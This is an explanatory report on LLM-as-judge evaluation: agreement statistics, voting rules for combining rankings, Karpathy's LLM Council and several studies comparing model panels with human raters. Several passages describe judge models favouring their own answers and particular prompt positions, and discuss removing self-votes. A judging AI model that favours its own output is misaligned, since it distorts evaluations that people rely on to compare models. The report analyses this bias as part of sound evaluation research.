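# Agreement among language model judges as a measure of answer quality

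## Grading answers when there is no answer key

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes replies to the text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who build or buy these models need to know which ones reply well. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have another language model, called the judge, grade them. The judge receives a question, one or more answers to evaluate (called candidate responses), and instructions on what makes an answer good. It returns a score, a preference or a ranking.

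Evaluators sometimes have a correct answer to check a response against, but often they don't. A request for a cover letter, or for advice on a quarrel with a neighbour, has many good answers and no answer key. One approach is to ask several judges which response they prefer, without telling them which model wrote each, and treat the one they agree on as the best. How well agreement can substitute for correctness depends first on how the judging works and what an agreement figure measures.

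### With a reference answer and without

In reference-based grading, the judge sees the question, the response and a reference answer chosen in advance as correct, and decides whether the response matches the reference. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, write the score as J(a, r), where J is the judge, a the response and r the reference. In reference-free judging there is no r, and the judge either rates one response, J(a), or compares two, J(a, b). A single rating depends on the instructions and on the judge's "internal model of what a quality output is".

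Grading against an answer key comes close to comparing two texts, and many language models do it about as well as people. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models and three human experts per item score 1,994 answers as right, partly right or wrong, with the correct answer shown beside each one. Each model graded every answer twice, with the response and the reference in opposite orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The humans agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.801, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 54 models, 27 agreed with the humans about that well or better.

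Without an answer key, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on ten mathematics questions, each with two responses shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Failures fell to 6 when the researchers instructed it to work out its own solution before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve each question separately and then put that solution in the judging prompt as a reference.

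GPT-4 itself wrote the reference in that last condition. So the model could often solve a problem but still graded answers to it wrongly when shown a wrong one. Part of the value of a reference seems to be that it gives the judge something to rely on other than the responses. A reference will also contain any mistakes its source made.

### From one judge to a panel

Zheng and colleagues also did the study that led researchers to accept model judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, most of them open-ended, and collected responses from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one. On the first part of each question, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters in 85% of comparisons, and the humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Votes from Chatbot Arena,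 a website where visitors choose between two unnamed models, gave similar results.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reported that strong judges match human preferences in over 80% of cases, but the rate depends a good deal on which models are compared. Agreement was about 70% when the two models had similar win rates and approached 100% when one was far better. The human votes were not very firm. When researchers showed GPT-4's judgment to voters who had disagreed with it, the voters were willing to switch in 34% of cases. The study established that a judge's preferences resemble people's, but it did not measure whether the preferred response was correct, and most of the prompts had no settled answer.

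A single judge can be biased, for example towards its own writing. Verga and colleagues at Cohere therefore replaced GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model graded separately, and the researchers combined right-or-wrong verdicts by majority vote and scores from 1 to 5 by taking the mean. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel reached a kappa of 0.763 with human graders, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, and cost seven to eight times less to run.

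The factual questions came with reference answers, so they tested the panel only at matching texts. GPT-4 also did poorly on them partly because of the prompt's wording. An instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725, which closes most of the gap. The other part of the study tested judging without a key, by having the judges compare responses to 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena with a baseline response. The panel's ranking of the models was closer to the ranking from human votes than GPT-4's was (a Kendall's tau of 0.778 against 0.667, again with 1 as perfect agreement). That is encouraging, but it shows agreement with human preferences on only one set of prompts.

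### The steps that panel methods share

Later systems differ in many details but mostly follow one procedure. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sets out the first five of these steps:

1. Every model under test answers the same questions.
2. The evaluator removes the models' names and gives the responses neutral labels such as "Answer 1". This makes the judging blind.
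3. The evaluator shuffles the responses separately for each judge, because judges tend to favour certain places in the prompt.
4. Each judge reads the question and all the responses and ranks them, without seeing the other judges' rankings.
5. The evaluator restores the names and combines the rankings by a voting rule, most simply the mean rank.
6. The evaluator reports how far the judges agreed.

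In Khan's own study, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each answered 25 questions. Each model then ranked all five answers to every question, including its own. Khan repeated the process five times. A first-place ranking earned 5 points and a last-place ranking earned 1. Claude had the highest average score, 3.49, and Mistral Large had the lowest, 2.33.

The five scores average 3.00, and would do so whatever the quality of the responses, because the points from 1 to 5 always average 3. Such scores therefore can't show that all five models got a question wrong, or that all five have improved since last year. Khan states that the index measures preference among models, not correctness.

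### Why panels rank

Marks out of ten are unreliable, although asking each judge for one seems simpler and would avoid that difficulty. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve judge models rated each response separately, ten times over, with a sampling setting that allowed some randomness. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

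The scores also bunched near the top. Two of the larger judges gave the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced its ties to about 27%. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong in isolation, and that a judge with nothing to compare them with gives high scores by default.

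The instability depends on the settings, and an evaluator can remove much of it by turning off the randomness. The bunching is harder to remove. Girrbach and colleagues propose keeping the rating but calculating it from the model's internal probabilities, for instance by averaging the possible scores, weighted by how likely the model was to print each one. This works only if the evaluator can see those probabilities.

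The more common solution is to compare responses with each other. This can be done in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and ten responses make 45. A ranking covers all ten in one prompt, and if the instructions forbid ties, the judge has to separate the responses even when there is no meaningful difference between them. A ranking also discards the size of the gaps, so a brilliant response and a mediocre one take first and second place just as two near-identical ones would.

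### Measuring agreement

The plainest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It misleads when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose two judges each approve 90% of responses, with no regard to what they read. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for joint approvals, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint rejections). Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

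$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. If our two judges agree in 85% of cases, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17.

The early results look weaker after correcting for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models from spring 2026, and found that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance, but chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when there are two equally common verdicts. The rest of the gap is probably because the 85% figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, while the kappa includes them. Zheng and colleagues' figure with ties is 66%, where random verdicts would agree 33% of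 the time, and the same formula gives a kappa of 0.49. Whether or not ties explain the gap, a kappa of 0.48 or 0.49 indicates only moderate agreement.

Kappa works for two judges and separate categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works for any number of judges, for missing verdicts and for numerical scores, where small differences should count less than large ones. As *Metric Match* (2026) explains, alpha is based on the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 minus that ratio, so it is 1 when the judges never differ. Alpha depends on which judges are on the panel. In *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of the novelty of models' outputs, it was 0.94 with Claude Opus 4.6 left out and 0.87 with GPT-5.4 left out.

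For rankings there are two further statistics. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair: it takes the number of pairs that both put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to +1 for identical rankings. Kendall's W covers a whole panel at once. With $m$ judges and $n$ responses, add up the ranks that each response receives to get its rank sum. The average rank sum is always $m(n+1)/2$. Square each response's distance from that average, and call the total of these squares $D$. Then

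$$W = \frac{12D}{m^2 \, n \, (n^2 - 1)}$$

When the judges agree, they rank the same response first and the same response last, so the rank sums spread out. If their rankings cancel out completely, the sums are equal and W is 0. The denominator scales W so that it is 1 when the judges are unanimous.

Random rankings by m judges produce an average W of 1/m, because a few judges will agree somewhat by luck. A W of 0 is nevertheless often taken to mean random rankings, as in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025). *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, points out that the same W therefore means different things for panels of different sizes. A W of 0.51 is well above chance for four judges but no better than chance for two.

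W also measures only how well the judges agree on order. *K-Bench* (2026) had three judges score nine models on requests from working scientists. The judges' rankings of the models gave a W of 0.955, which is close to unanimous, but their average scores ranged from 5.37 to 6.38 because one judge was stricter than the other two. This supports using ranks rather than raw scores, since the judges largely agreed on the order despite scoring at different levels. They differed most over scientific accuracy and least over how well the models communicated. Finding out whether the strict judge or the two lenient ones had the level right would require a reference from outside the panel.

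### Five judges and three answers

In an invented example, five judges rank three responses, X, Y and Z. Three judges rank them in the order X, Y, Z, and the other two in the order Y, Z, X.

| Response | Rank from three judges | Rank from two judges | Rank sum | Mean rank | Grade if the key matches Y | Grade if the key matches Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
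| Z | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2.6 | 0 | 1 |

Y wins because it has the lowest mean rank, although X has the most first places. The rank sums average 10, and their squared deviations from that average are 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 14. W is therefore 12 × 14 / (25 × 24) = 0.28.

A W of 0.28 is weak agreement. Five judges ranking at random would average 0.2, and they would reach 0.28 or more about 37% of the time. *GYROval* converts W into the average correlation between pairs of judges with the formula $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$, which gives 0.1 here. This low figure doesn't show that the judges form two blocs, each in perfect internal agreement. A judge from one bloc and a judge from the other order only one of the three pairs of answers the same way, so the tau between them is −1/3.

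If an answer key matches Y, the panel's winner, Y gets a grade of 1 and Z gets 0. If the key shows that only Z is correct, the grades are reversed, even though the panel ranked Z last. The rankings and mean ranks are the same in both cases, and W is still 0.28 because its formula doesn't include the correct answer.

A stronger consensus would not have helped. If all five judges had ranked X first, Y second and Z third, Kendall's W would have been 1, but the correct response, Z, would have been in last place.

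### Reliability and validity

This example separates two properties that measurement theory calls reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across judges or repetitions. Validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using model judges, calls scores valid when one can meaningfully interpret them in relation to the concept under assessment. W, alpha and the kappa between two judges all measure reliability. Kappa between a judge and an answer key is evidence about validity, provided the key is right. Both kappas use the same formula, so a reader has to check whether a reported kappa compares a judge with another judge or with an answer key.

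A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased. One that always picked the first response, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring responses in one position.

The judges were also compared against human preference labels from MT-Bench and objective correctness labels from JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B performed similarly on preferences, with kappas of 0.489 and 0.465, but on correctness they scored 0.875 and 0.283. Validating both judges only against human preferences would have given little warning that Llama was poor at identifying correct answers.

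Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested validity more directly by editing the text under judgment. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style, but change it when an edit alters the claim itself, for example by turning a possible improvement in one river basin into an improvement in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim stronger or weaker. With the seven judges set to comparable levels of steadiness, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits to the claim. Chen and colleagues prove that neither rate limits the other. They conclude that methods which raise agreement, including pooling several judges, give no reason to expect better sensitivity to changes in the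 claim.

The numbers come from one narrow kind of judgment, and an ordinary ranking task may be easier. In the same paper, simple predictors that used only the surface form of the responses reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, which earlier studies had used as a standard. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the content at all.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) compared model judges directly with human raters. Two small models run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same responses. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967. In the paper's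 title, "reliability" means agreement with people, which this report treats as evidence of validity, and "consistency" is one form of what this report calls reliability.

The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, more than either judge's did with the human scores. On average, LLaMA scored the responses 23 points higher than the people did, and Qwen nearly 10 points higher. An evaluator with only the two judges would have seen steady scores and moderate agreement, and could not have discovered that both scored too high. The exact figures probably won't carry over to a panel of today's best models, because both judges are weak by current standards and the responses came from GPT-2, a very old and small model. But an evaluator without a key should still worry that judges can agree with each other while scoring too high.

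## Karpathy's LLM Council and the choice of voting rule

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released LLM Council, a program in which several models answer a user's question and then rank one another's answers. According to VentureBeat, he wrote it over a weekend, largely with AI assistants, because he wanted to read a book in the company of several models. Karpathy published no test of the quality of the council's rankings. His public code combines four rankings into one by averaging the ranks, but a different voting rule can produce a different winner from the same rankings. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such rules.

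### How the council reaches an answer

The default council consisted of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. After the user types a question, the program goes through three stages:

1. It sends the question to all four models at once, and each answers without seeing the others' work.
2. It labels the answers "Response A" to "Response D" and sends them to every model. Each model writes down what every response does well and poorly, and ends with a ranking from best to worst.
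3. A "chairman" model, by default Gemini 3, reads the answers and the reviews and writes the final answer.

Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that the models "review and rank each other's work", and VentureBeat wrote that each model evaluates the others' responses for accuracy and insight. The code differs slightly on both points. All four models receive the same prompt containing all four responses, so each model also ranks its own answer, without being told which one that is. The ranking prompt leaves each model to decide what makes a response good. It doesn't list accuracy or insight as criteria, although a sample review in it describes one response as accurate.

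The program averages each response's positions across the rankings and sorts the responses by that mean, lowest first. A model's ranking of its own answer therefore makes up a quarter of that answer's score. If a model ranks its own answer first when it should have come third, the answer's mean rank improves by half a place, which may be enough to change the order.

Shuffling the responses between judges is a usual precaution, but Karpathy's program doesn't do it. Any preference the judges share for certain positions in the prompt therefore carries over into the mean ranks.

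The chairman also receives each answer with the model's name attached. It receives the full text of the reviews but not the mean ranks, which the program calculates separately and returns alongside the final answer. The chairman can therefore overrule the panel, so a good final answer isn't evidence that the ranking was right.

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology (2026)* adapted Karpathy's code for eye-disease cases. In that version, the chair too saw only anonymous responses, and a judge then evaluated its final answer in the same format as the individual models' answers. This comparison can show whether the whole process helps, but not whether the ranking helped, because the chair might do just as well by picking the best parts of four unranked answers.

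### What Karpathy observed

Karpathy reported that the models often preferred another model's response to their own, but this is weak evidence against self-preference. With four equally good responses, an impartial judge would put another model's response first 75% of the time. A judge that put its own response first 40% of the time, rather than 25%, would be favouring itself heavily but would still choose another model's response 60% of the time.

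When Karpathy used the council to read book chapters, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and put Claude last. Karpathy found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini's answers, which he called "condensed and processed". VentureBeat suggested that the models might share a taste for long answers. That is plausible, and experiments have measured a length bias in other judges. But GPT-5.1's answers may also have been more complete, while Karpathy cared more about brevity, which was not a criterion in the ranking prompt. One reader's impressions can't establish which explanation is right, and there is no answer key for commentary on a chapter. The case does show that a panel can consistently agree on a response that its user wouldn't have chosen.

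### Products that show agreement instead of scoring it

Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity released features with similar names in 2026. Perplexity's Model Council sends a query to three models, and another model combines their responses into one answer that marks where they agree and diverge, according to the trade publication CIOL. Microsoft announced its Council on 30 March 2026 in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher (gauravanand, 2026)*. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes. The user can read both reports in full, according to Microsoft's help page. Neither product has the models rank anonymised answers. Both show agreement between models that answered the same question, not between judges of the answers, and leave the user to interpret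 it.

### Three ways to combine the same rankings

An evaluator who wants a ranking, though, has to choose a voting rule, and the choice can change the result. Most of the available rules come from the study of elections, including the Borda count, Copeland's method and the Kemeny–Young method. These three don't all give the same ranking in the previous section's invented example, where three judges ranked the responses X, Y, Z and two ranked them Y, Z, X.

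**Borda.** With $n$ responses, each judge gives $n-1$ points to the response it ranks first, $n-2$ to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. If $r_{ik}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives response $i$, and there are $m$ judges, the total for response $i$ is

$$B_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} (n - r_{ik}) = mn - \sum_{k=1}^{m} r_{ik}$$

The number $mn$ is the same for every response, so the response with the lowest mean rank always has the highest Borda total. Karpathy's program is therefore equivalent to a Borda count. Khan's scale from 5 points to 1 is too, since it only adds one point per ranking to every response. In the example, X gets 2 points from each of three judges and none from the other two, for a total of 6. Y gets 1 point from each of three judges and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. Z gets a total of 2, so Y wins.

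The **Copeland** method treats each pair of responses as a separate contest, won by the response that more judges prefer. A response's score is its number of wins minus its number of losses, regardless of the size of each majority. If three of five judges prefer X to both Y and Z, and all five prefer Y to Z, then X scores 2, Y scores 0 and Z scores −2, so X wins.

**Kemeny–Young.** This method looks for the complete order that the judges contradict least. For any proposed order $\sigma$, take each judge's ranking $\pi_k$ and count the pairs of responses that the two put in opposite orders. Call that count $D(\sigma, \pi_k)$. The method chooses the order with the smallest total over all the judges:

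$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{m} D(\sigma, \pi_k)$$

Three responses can be ranked in six orders, so the example can be worked out in full. Each number below is how many judges disagree with the proposed order of that pair.

| Proposed order | X against Y | X against Z | Y against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Y, X, Z | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Y, Z, X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
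| X, Z, Y | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Z, X, Y | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Z, Y, X | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Kemeny–Young chooses X, Y, Z, with 4 disagreements. The order that Borda gives, Y, X, Z, has 5.

Copeland and Kemeny–Young give the same result here, but they can differ when the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Each response then has one win and one loss, so Copeland gives a three-way tie. Every possible ranking contradicts at least one of the majorities, and Kemeny–Young selects the ranking that contradicts only the narrowest one. If all three majorities are the same size, Kemeny–Young also gives a tie.

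Six responses can be ordered in 720 ways and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion, so an evaluator with many responses may have to settle for an approximate search. It is also easy to make mistakes when counting disagreements by hand. Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with the rankings A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B, and give B, A, C as the answer, but that order has four disagreements, while A, B, C has only three.

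### Whether X or Y should win

The objection to Borda is that Y wins only because Z is in the comparison. Without Z, three judges would have ranked X above Y and two would have ranked Y above X, so X would have won under every rule. The two judges who prefer Y put Z between Y and X, which adds a point to Y's lead over X on each of their ballots. Adding a weak model to an evaluation can therefore change which of two strong models comes first.

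However, Borda takes into account that two of the five judges ranked X last, which the majority methods ignore. When more than half the judges submit the same ranking, Kemeny–Young returns that ranking, however the other judges voted.

The statistical argument for Kemeny–Young is that it gives the maximum-likelihood ranking under certain models of how judges err, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling (2026)* notes. In the simplest of these models, the responses have a true order, and each judge independently puts any pair in the right order with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. Each pair on which a judge disagrees with a proposed order divides that order's likelihood by $p/(1-p)$, so the order with the fewest disagreements has the highest likelihood.

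In the example, suppose $p$ is 0.6 and all six orders were equally likely to begin with. X, Y, Z is then the most likely order, but its probability is only about 42%. Adding up the probabilities of the orders in which each response comes first gives X a 47.4% chance of being the best and Y a 46.5% chance. If the judges are worse, with $p$ at 0.55, Y leads X by 44% to 40%. So even in this model, when the judges are poor, Borda's choice can be more likely to be the best than the top response in the most likely order.

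All these figures depend on the judges erring independently. If the three that agree were near-copies of one model, it would make more sense to count them as one judge. That would leave one ranking of X, Y, Z and two of Y, Z, X, so Y would win under all three rules. In a case like this, the judges' independence matters more than the voting rule.

### The test against human rankings

Gao and colleagues posted their study in October 2025 and revised it in April 2026. They used six models from 2024: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question and then ranked all six responses, including its own, which were anonymous and in random order. The prompts ruled out ties and listed criteria for each kind of task, such as accuracy, rigour and clarity for mathematics, and originality, structure and expressive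 language for creative writing.

The questions came from seven existing test sets, with 50 to 114 questions from each, and three new sets. The researchers had GPT-4 write the new sets in case the models had seen the older questions in training. For every question, they combined the six rankings under each voting rule and compared the result with the models' standing on Chatbot Arena, using the part of its leaderboard closest to the task where one existed. Their main measure was the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when plotting one set of numbers against the other gives a rising straight line.

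On the GPT-4-written general questions, Kemeny–Young had the highest average correlation with the human ranking, at 0.367, followed by Copeland at 0.342 and Borda at 0.302. The best single judge, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, had 0.313, and the six judges averaged 0.21. With Kemeny–Young, the panel did much better than a judge picked at random but only slightly better than the best judge, which an evaluator couldn't have identified without human rankings.

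The results varied widely between questions. For Kemeny–Young the standard deviation was 0.540, larger than the 0.45 that random rankings of six responses would produce. On a quarter of the questions the correlation was −0.214 or lower, meaning that the panel's ranking tended somewhat to reverse the human one. With about 50 questions, each average has a standard error of nearly 0.08, so this set alone is weak evidence of any difference between the rules. Another table in the paper gives 0.436 for Kemeny–Young on what appears to be the same set, slightly below the 0.452 for Dodgson's method, which scores a response by how many swaps in the judges' rankings it would need to beat every other response.

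The comparison across all ten sets is more convincing. Kemeny–Young had a higher average correlation than Borda on every set, though only by about 0.02 to 0.08, and beat the best single judge on nine. The table shows five sets. Its last two columns come from a separate comparison, in which Gao and colleagues averaged the rankings over all the questions in a set before comparing them with the human ranking.

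| Questions | Best single judge | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny–Young | Whole set: Kemeny–Young | Whole set: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.941 | 0.319 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.656 | 0.662 | 0.664 | 0.707 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.557 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.592 | 0.907 | 0.311 |
| Chinese exams (CEval) | 0.376 | 0.321 | 0.326 | 0.365 | 0.714 | 0.227 |
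| Creative writing | 0.465 | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.486 | 0.914 | none |

Instant-runoff voting, a popular rule that repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places, did badly, with an average correlation of −0.151 on the general questions. This is probably because, with only six judges ranking six responses, several responses often get no first places. Their order then depends on how the program breaks ties.

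### Whole datasets and the comparison with accuracy

The whole-set correlations are much higher because errors on individual questions tend to cancel out in the average. These correlations also come from only six models, which form 15 pairs. Kendall's tau was 0.867 for both school mathematics and creative writing, which means that the panel and the human voters ordered 14 of the 15 pairs the same way. On the Chinese exams tau was 0.467, so the panel and the voters disagreed about four pairs.

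Gao and colleagues also ranked the models by the share of questions they answered correctly, and found that the panel's ranking was generally closer to the human ranking than this one was. They write that this held on every benchmark, but in their own figures for MMLU the accuracy ranking was closer, at 0.932 to the panel's 0.919.

This doesn't show that the panel is better than the answer key, because both were compared with human preference, and an answer key isn't meant to predict which of two correct solutions people like better. The school mathematics questions are also easy, so the models probably got nearly the same number right, and one or two questions could change the accuracy ranking. A panel can still tell the models apart by how clearly they explain their working, which Chatbot Arena voters would notice too. The 0.941 is good evidence that the panel captures such preferences,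 but not that it would catch a wrong solution with a clear explanation.

### Mathematics and creative writing

For single questions, the panel's rankings were closer to the human ones in school mathematics than in creative writing, with average correlations of 0.695 and 0.486. The mathematics correlations also varied less, with the middle half falling between 0.600 and 0.886, compared with 0.314 to 0.800 for writing. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to clearer criteria in mathematics. All judges have the same reason to mark down a wrong arithmetic result, but they may reasonably differ over how original a story is.

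That can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese exam questions have definite correct answers but had the lowest correlation of the five sets in the table. Accuracy matched the human ranking even less well there, so perhaps Chinese-language voters on Chatbot Arena reward something other than exam performance. On the harder mathematics questions that GPT-4 wrote, the average fell to 0.563, not far above creative writing, possibly because the judges were less able to tell which solutions were correct. If the judges' criteria and their competence both matter, a panel will be most dependable on easy questions with clear answers, where an answer key is usually available anyway.

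The human ranking is also a weak standard for a single question. Chatbot Arena fits one quality score per model to a very large number of votes on different prompts. A model with a high score can still write a dull story, and a judge that correctly ranked that story last would agree less with the human ranking. A low correlation on one question might therefore reflect either bad judgment or good judgment of an untypical response. People disagree more about stories than about sums, and models probably vary more in how well their stories turn out, so this problem may account for part of the gap. Separating the two causes would require human rankings of the same six responses, which the study didn't collect. Across a hundred writing prompts, the untypical responses largely average out, and the correlation rises to 0.914.

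### Leaving out a model's own vote

Gao and colleagues also repeated the Kemeny–Young calculation without each model's ranking of itself. They conclude that the rule largely neutralises self-preference, because the models' average positions moved by at most 0.42 of a place. But smaller shifts changed the winner on the mathematics questions written by GPT-4. When models could vote for themselves, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o came first with an average position of 2.25, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.37. Without the self-votes, Sonnet led by 2.33 to 2.51.

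Dropping self-votes leaves gaps in the rankings, but Kemeny–Young can still count every pair that a judge did rank. This also lets judges rank fewer responses, which can save money. In a further experiment with six models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, each judge ranked three responses instead of six, and the correlations with the human ranking stayed close to those from complete rankings. An evaluator with many models to compare could therefore leave out self-votes with little loss of agreement with the human ranking, but in a council of four like Karpathy's, only three judges would then rank each response.

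## Twenty models rank one another on emotional intelligence

Panels would be most useful on questions of taste and tact, which have no answer key and on which people often disagree. The fullest early test on such questions is the Language Model Council, in which 20 models gave advice on personal conflicts and then judged one another's advice. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues described it in *Language Model Council* (2024), published in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, are long superseded, so their places in the ranking no longer matter, but the scoring method and the design choices that caused trouble are still in use.

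### How the council wrote, answered and judged its test

The 20 models, which came from eight organisations, wrote the test dilemmas, responded to them and judged the responses. They started from the very short scenarios in EmoBench, an existing test of emotional intelligence. In one, a woman learns that her younger brother is being bullied, but he begs her not to tell their parents. Each model expanded five scenarios into longer first-person stories that end by asking for advice, which gave 100 dilemmas. Every model then responded to every dilemma in at most 250 words.

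Zhao and colleagues had the judges compare each model's responses with those of a single baseline model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B. Each judge was given a dilemma, the baseline's response and one other model's response, without the models' names. It wrote a short explanation and then chose one of four verdicts, from "the first is significantly better" to "the second is significantly better". It could not call a tie. It judged each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. This produced 76,000 verdicts, a tenth of the 760,000 needed to compare every model with every other.

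The swap was necessary because the average judge preferred the same response in both orders only 49.2% of the time. Random choice would give about the same rate, although many judges leaned heavily towards one position. Zhao and colleagues counted each contradictory pair of verdicts as a tie. This stops a response from winning because of its position, but it also means that about half the comparisons gave no information about which response was better.

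### From verdicts to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns wins and losses into a ranking. It gives each model $i$ a positive number $\pi_i$, its strength, and assumes that the chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. When every model has faced only the baseline, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. If the baseline's strength is 1, a model that beats it with probability $p$ has a strength of $p/(1-p)$.

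The council's winner, Qwen1.5-110B, scored 65.6, and GPT-4o came second with 59.2. The baseline's score is fixed at 50, so the other scores can be read as expected win rates against it, in percent. That gives Qwen1.5-110B a strength of 0.656/0.344, or 1.91, and GPT-4o a strength of 0.592/0.408, or 1.45. The predicted chance that Qwen1.5-110B beats GPT-4o is 1.91/(1.91 + 1.45), or about 57%, although no judge compared the two directly.

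With a single baseline, the method ranks models in the same order as their win rates. It also predicts results for pairs that were never compared, but these predictions assume that one number per model, its strength, is enough. No set of strengths can reproduce a cycle of preferences like the one in the previous section, and a single baseline can't reveal such cycles because the other models are never compared with each other.

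### How sharply the scores separate the models

The study's main measure is separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Zhao and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing random samples from the verdicts 100 times and recalculating the scores each time. GPT-4o's interval was 58.0 to 60.9 and GPT-4 Turbo's was 56.3 to 59.2, so the council's scores didn't separate the two. Qwen1.5-110B's interval started at 64.4, which separated it from both.

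The full council separated 172 of the 190 possible pairs of models (90.5%), and the average single judge separated about 101 (53.3%). But the council reached 90.5% only when every judge's verdict counted as a separate vote. When Zhao and colleagues instead reduced the 20 verdicts on each comparison to a majority decision, the council separated 73.7% of pairs, the same share that one judge, Mistral Large, separated on its own.

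In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues say the higher figure is probably due to the larger number of ratings. Twenty times as many independent votes would make the intervals about 4.5 times narrower. The votes are not fully independent, though, because all 20 judges read the same responses to the same 100 dilemmas. The pooled intervals are therefore probably too narrow for predicting results on new dilemmas.

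Like Kendall's W, separability can't show whether the order is right, so evidence of validity has to come from outside the panel. Reversing every vote would leave the widths of the intervals and the 90.5% separability unchanged, but it would put the council's last-placed model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, first.

### Comparison with human raters

Zhao and colleagues gathered that evidence by recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After removing those who failed attention checks, they had 102 participants, most from the United Kingdom. The participants compared responses to 120 of the dilemma pairings and gave 1,343 ratings, about 11 for each pairing. To save money, the researchers included only nine of the 20 models.

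The council's ranking of the nine had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the human one. This statistic compares each model's positions in two rankings. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two positions and there are $n$ models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

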